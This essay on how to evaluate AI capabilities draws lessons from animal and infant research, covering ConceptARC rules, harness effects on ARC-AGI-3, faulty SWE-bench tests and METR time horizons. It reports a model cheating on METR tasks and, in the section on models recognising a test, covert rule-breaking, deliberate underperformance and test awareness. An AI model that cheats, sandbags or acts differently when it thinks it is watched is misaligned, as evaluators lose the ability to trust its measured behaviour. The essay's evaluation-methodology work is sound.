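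Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using the questioner's small movements as cues to stop tapping.

A draft of *Position* also describes chimpanzees that, more than 90% of the time, picked the picture matching one they had just seen. Control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, rather than learning to match. In a similar task, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. A high score on a small set of problems can therefore come from a different process than the same score on a large set.

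The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out six principles in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2025. Her written account is *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
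3. Vary the problems, to test whether success is robust and generalizes.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a good score.
5. Consider whether performance reflects competence.
6. Analyse the failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example of how to follow it is the long dispute over infants' preference for helpers, in which one group suspected that babies just liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill.

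One objection is that comparing language models with animals isn't worthwhile, because the models learn from so much data and depend so heavily on language. Rane and colleagues answer that animal researchers already use the same basic designs to study very different kinds of intelligence. I think a stronger answer is that a control doesn't require the subjects to be alike at all.

 

The experimenter only has to ask what else could produce the behaviour. Boredom or a liking for movement, for example, could affect how long a baby looks, and a language model's test score could be due to having seen the answers in training or to a fault in the scoring.

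### Right answers for unintended reasons

Mitchell's group looked for such alternatives in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are simpler than those in the related Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose designer based it on notions of objects, number and space from research on core knowledge.

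In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule. The researchers then sorted the rules into those the designers had intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

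In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. That gave the right answer, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Two invented rows show how to tell the rules apart:

| Row of colour codes | Middle colour | Second smallest code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 4 |
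| 7, 1, 4 | 1 | 4 |

Only the second row can distinguish a solver who understands "middle" from one who sorts numbers. The drawbridge experiment needed a group with no box for a similar purpose, to separate two possible explanations of the same behaviour.

On text versions of the puzzles, o3 got 76% of the grids right when it could also run Python code. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73%. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Summarising these results in her talk, Mitchell said that when their answers were right, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

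The human figure is uncertain because the rules people gave for about 19% of their correct answers were unclear or missing, so the researchers couldn't classify them. The rule clearly matched the intended one for 74% of correct answers, or 91% of those the researchers could classify. If all the unclassified rules were unintended ones, people would have done no better than o3. This is unlikely, since many people may just have written carelessly, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

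People also never saw the numbers, so they couldn't have sorted them as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take such shortcuts if they had to work from numbers. They reply that other researchers had used scores from the same text format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the rules count against that claim whether or not people would take the same shortcuts.

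It's also unclear whether a model's stated rule produced its answer. The grids followed the stated rules in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. That makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could reach an answer some other way and then write a rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain a hunch.

All three models date from 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. There is still reason to ask about the rule, because a higher score on the same puzzles wouldn't show which rule a newer model used.

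### One model, two scores

The same model can also get very different scores depending on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each game is about by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games.

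In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
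|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

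OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

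Elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a system can do. Infant researchers do something similar when they replace a cloth that a baby has to lift with a button that a baby can push. If the games are meant to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, Astra's score of 62.7% is too low, because Astra could do better when it kept its reasoning. If they are also meant to test whether the model can decide what is worth writing down, the lower score may be the right one. ARC Prize reports both scores. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies.

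Comparisons between models are misleading when the set-up differs. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### Faults in the scoring

Even a good set-up produces a misleading score if the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems. A model changes some software, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

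OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that isn't given in the problem. Even if every problem outside the audit was sound, about 16% of the benchmark had faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

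The bad tests lower a capable model's score, while prior exposure raises any model's score. A model that remembers the original solution may even pass a faulty test because it knows the name the test requires. So a higher score alone doesn't show whether a model is better at programming or at recall.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken too.

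Sometimes the tests work as intended but researchers have to decide what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) reported three estimates from the same data:

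| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the attempts with cheating are left out.

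None of these treatments shows whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating. A model may cheat because it cannot do the work or because cheating is an easier way to get the marks. Leaving out the cheating attempts, like leaving out fussy babies, may produce a sample that is not typical. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement.

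### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is in an experiment, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests. This differs from the case of Clever Hans, who responded to what his questioners knew without understanding that he was being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the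 improvement came from models recognising the tests.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this is mainly a problem for tests of what it tends to do, because recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help it solve the equations. But it can also affect tests of ability if the model has some reason to do badly. Infant researchers worry about babies who are bored or distracted, but they don't have to consider whether a 5-month-old is hiding what it knows.

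### Why failure doesn't prove inability

Infants who look longer at an impossible event may still fail to search for a hidden toy. Small language models also do better on some measures of an ability than on others. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use "task demands" to mean the challenges a test poses beyond the ability it is meant to measure.

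To test whether a language model can judge grammar, researchers can ask it which of two sentences is grammatical. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and check whether the grammatical one is more probable. Mitchell cites the finding that several small models did well when researchers compared probabilities but poorly when the models had to make the judgement explicitly. Someone who tested them only with questions would have concluded that they couldn't tell the sentences apart.

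The ConceptARC study found another example when the models received the puzzles as pictures. They did very badly at producing the grids, but they stated the intended rule more often than they got the grid right:

| | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the models were given pictures, they often misjudged the size of the grid, which would make an answer wrong even if they had found the intended rule. When they were given text, they could reach the right answer using an unintended rule. Scores on the same benchmark therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from pictures.

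Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against two ways of underrating models. One is to overlook outside factors that make a competent model perform worse. The other is to dismiss a model's method as not genuine competence because people would solve the problem differently. The second warning applies to ConceptARC, where calling a rule "unintended" means only that the designers had another one in mind. An unusual rule would be a good one if it worked on every new case. Sorting the colour codes is a poor rule because it stops working when someone renumbers the colours.

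Paulus's worry that defenders can explain away any failure applies to models too. A failure is better evidence that a model can't do a task if the model has passed an easier version in the same format, and if trying several sensible set-ups has made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% didn't meet the second condition, because two changes of setting made a difference.

### Why success may not generalize

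Mitchell and Martha Lewis used letter puzzles to test whether success on familiar problems carries over to unfamiliar versions. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees "abc" change to "abd" and has to change "pqrs" in the same way. Earlier work had found that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. A solver that has grasped "the next one in the sequence" should be able to use a new sequence. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, so the result is most useful as an example of a good control.

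In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic check by writing a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It got at least one of the ten right in 93% of puzzles, but all ten right in only 23%.

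Qwen often seems to have only part of the rule. But getting all ten grids right is a strict standard, because one wrong cell makes a grid wrong. A solver who knew the rule perfectly but slipped on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The study also has no human results on the new puzzles, so it doesn't show that people would be more consistent. If Qwen had the same 63% chance of solving every grid, whatever the puzzle, it would get all ten right in about 1% of puzzles. It did so in 23%, which suggests that it had reliable rules for a fair number of puzzles and weak or partial ones for many others.

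The model was also much better at some concepts than at others. It solved 83% of the grids about the centre of something, 36% of those about whether things are the same or different, and 33% of those that involve counting. Saying that it can reason abstractly doesn't describe its performance very well at either end of that range.

### What researchers can do with machines

Researchers can give a language model the same problem repeatedly and start afresh each time, which they can't do with a baby. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, but the models gave the same type of rule all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles that could be compared. A single odd rule is therefore weak evidence about how a model generally solves that puzzle.

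Repeated runs matter even more for rare successes. If a model can do something dangerous in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time, while fifty independent attempts would all miss it only about 8% of the time.

Researchers can also control what a model learns from, which they could do with newly hatched chicks but never with babies. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model called VARC from scratch on their puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, and it solved all ten of a puzzle's test grids in 2% of puzzles. When they trained it again with 24 examples per rule, it solved 77.4% of the same grids, and all ten in 58.3% of puzzles. So a lack of examples accounts for much of the first model's failure.

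Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a problem and answering. Mondorf and colleagues recorded these in Qwen just after it had read the three examples. They measured how often two puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar internal states than two that call for different operations. Chance would give 50%. In the middle of the network the figure was 73.4%, and it was 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. A calculation from visual features alone reached about 60%. The internal states therefore carry some information about the operation beyond what the researchers' measures of appearance could explain.

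The model may not use that information. VARC's internal states separated the operations more clearly than Qwen's, at 86.2%, although the version of VARC they came from solved far fewer grids. Well-organised internal states evidently aren't enough to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational, and suggest intervening. Researchers could push the internal state for a "recolour" puzzle towards the states typical of "move" puzzles, and see whether the model starts moving objects instead.

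*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports this kind of experiment on a simpler question. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that seemed to stand for Texas and replaced them with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is good evidence that it was using the state as an intermediate step. The researchers caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clear cases may not be typical. Outsiders can't do this with most leading models, because the companies don't release the internal states. Mondorf and colleagues could look inside Qwen because its developers had published the model.

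### When behaviour is enough

For many decisions, it doesn't matter how a model gets its results. A company that wants software repaired needs to know how often the repairs work on its own code. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it can break into that system, whether it reasoned its way in or remembered how. Animal researchers use the word "functionally" for claims of this kind. They say that adult meerkats "functionally" teach their pups because the adults bring them injured prey to practise on. The term leaves open whether the adults have any idea what the pups know.

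METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a safety judgement can rely on behaviour without a theory of understanding. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, citing a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend, and no important changes to its design, training incentives or what it could act on.

Behaviour alone is better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers chose poor settings or that the model didn't use its full ability. A judgement of low risk also has to cover situations that nobody tested, so it depends on whether the model will behave the same way when the problems change. Testers can predict this better if they know whether the model has learned to find the middle of a row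 or to sort the colour codes.
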